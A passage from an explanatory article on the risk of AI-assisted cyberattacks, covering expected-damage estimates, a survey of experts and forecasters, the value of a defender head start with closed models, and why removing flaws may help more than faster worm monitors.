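Suppose the annual probability of an attack is 10 per cent from criminal groups, 20 per cent from one class of states and zero from everyone else. The overall probability of an attack is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. If an attack would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected loss is $2.8 billion a year.

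They then model a case in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write these powerful exploits within three months. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, compared with about five states in the top class. They estimate the additional expected damage from the first major attack at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

This calculation assumes that the same AI doesn't help defenders, so it can't show which side would gain overall. It also assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

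They also surveyed people directly, in two rounds. Eight security experts and 13 successful forecasters answered the first, in July and August 2025. The second, which ended in January 2026, drew 13 forecasters but only four experts. The median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold in the AI scenario, to tens of billions of dollars. With so few experts, one or two different answers could have moved the experts' median considerably.

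The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. At the time, leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits. Anthropic's Mythos model then proved far better at both, and Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. But they did not think AI had reached the threshold, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

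### A head start for defenders

One response is to let defenders use a powerful model before attackers can. In the earlier example with 100 flaws, each side finds half and defenders repair all they find, which leaves attackers 25 to use. If defenders have instead found and repaired 90 by the time attackers find half, attackers have five.

The typical survey respondent expected a four-month head start to reduce the risk, but estimates of how much varied widely. Some respondents argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit. Respondents expected that if the company instead kept the model on its own servers and refused dangerous requests, this would stop mainly less skilled attackers.

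Defenders may already have a longer head start than four months. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. If patches were ready on the first day and were installed at the rate used earlier, the extra time would cut the share of machines still unpatched from nearly 40 per cent to about 21 per cent.

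Defenders benefit from this gap only if they can use the closed model without restrictions. A company that blocks hacking requests from everyone also blocks people who want to test their own software. The gap also doesn't protect against attackers who steal access to a closed model or have a powerful model of their own.

### Fewer flaws or faster monitors?

Removing flaws and isolating machines may help more than making monitors faster. Against a worm that guesses addresses, fixing or isolating nine-tenths of the vulnerable machines gives a monitor ten times as long to blacklist each infected machine. This helps as much as making the monitor ten times as fast, and the protected machines stay safe even if the monitor fails.

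Safer design also works where no monitor could react in time. A flash worm might infect most of its targets in half a second, but it can't infect a machine that lacks the flaw it exploits. Developers can prevent many memory overflows, for example, by writing programs in languages that check the length of incoming data. Using these languages wouldn't stop a worm that logs in with stolen passwords, but stricter isolation could limit how many machines each password gives access to.

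The main objection is that old systems stay in use for years. Lohn and Jackson point out that some may never be patchable, and that owners can't easily switch others off for updates. Conficker remained on millions of machines long after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. Owners of old systems don't benefit from safer new software until they replace those systems.

Even partial replacement would give a monitor more time. If only 36,000 of the 360,000 machines vulnerable to the Code-Red-like worm remained in use, the worm would take about 35 hours to reach half of them, compared with a little over four hours to reach half of the original group.

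That calculation assumes the old machines are spread evenly across the Internet. In a hospital or factory where most of the equipment is old, a worm that scanned nearby addresses would find almost as many victims as before, and just as quickly.
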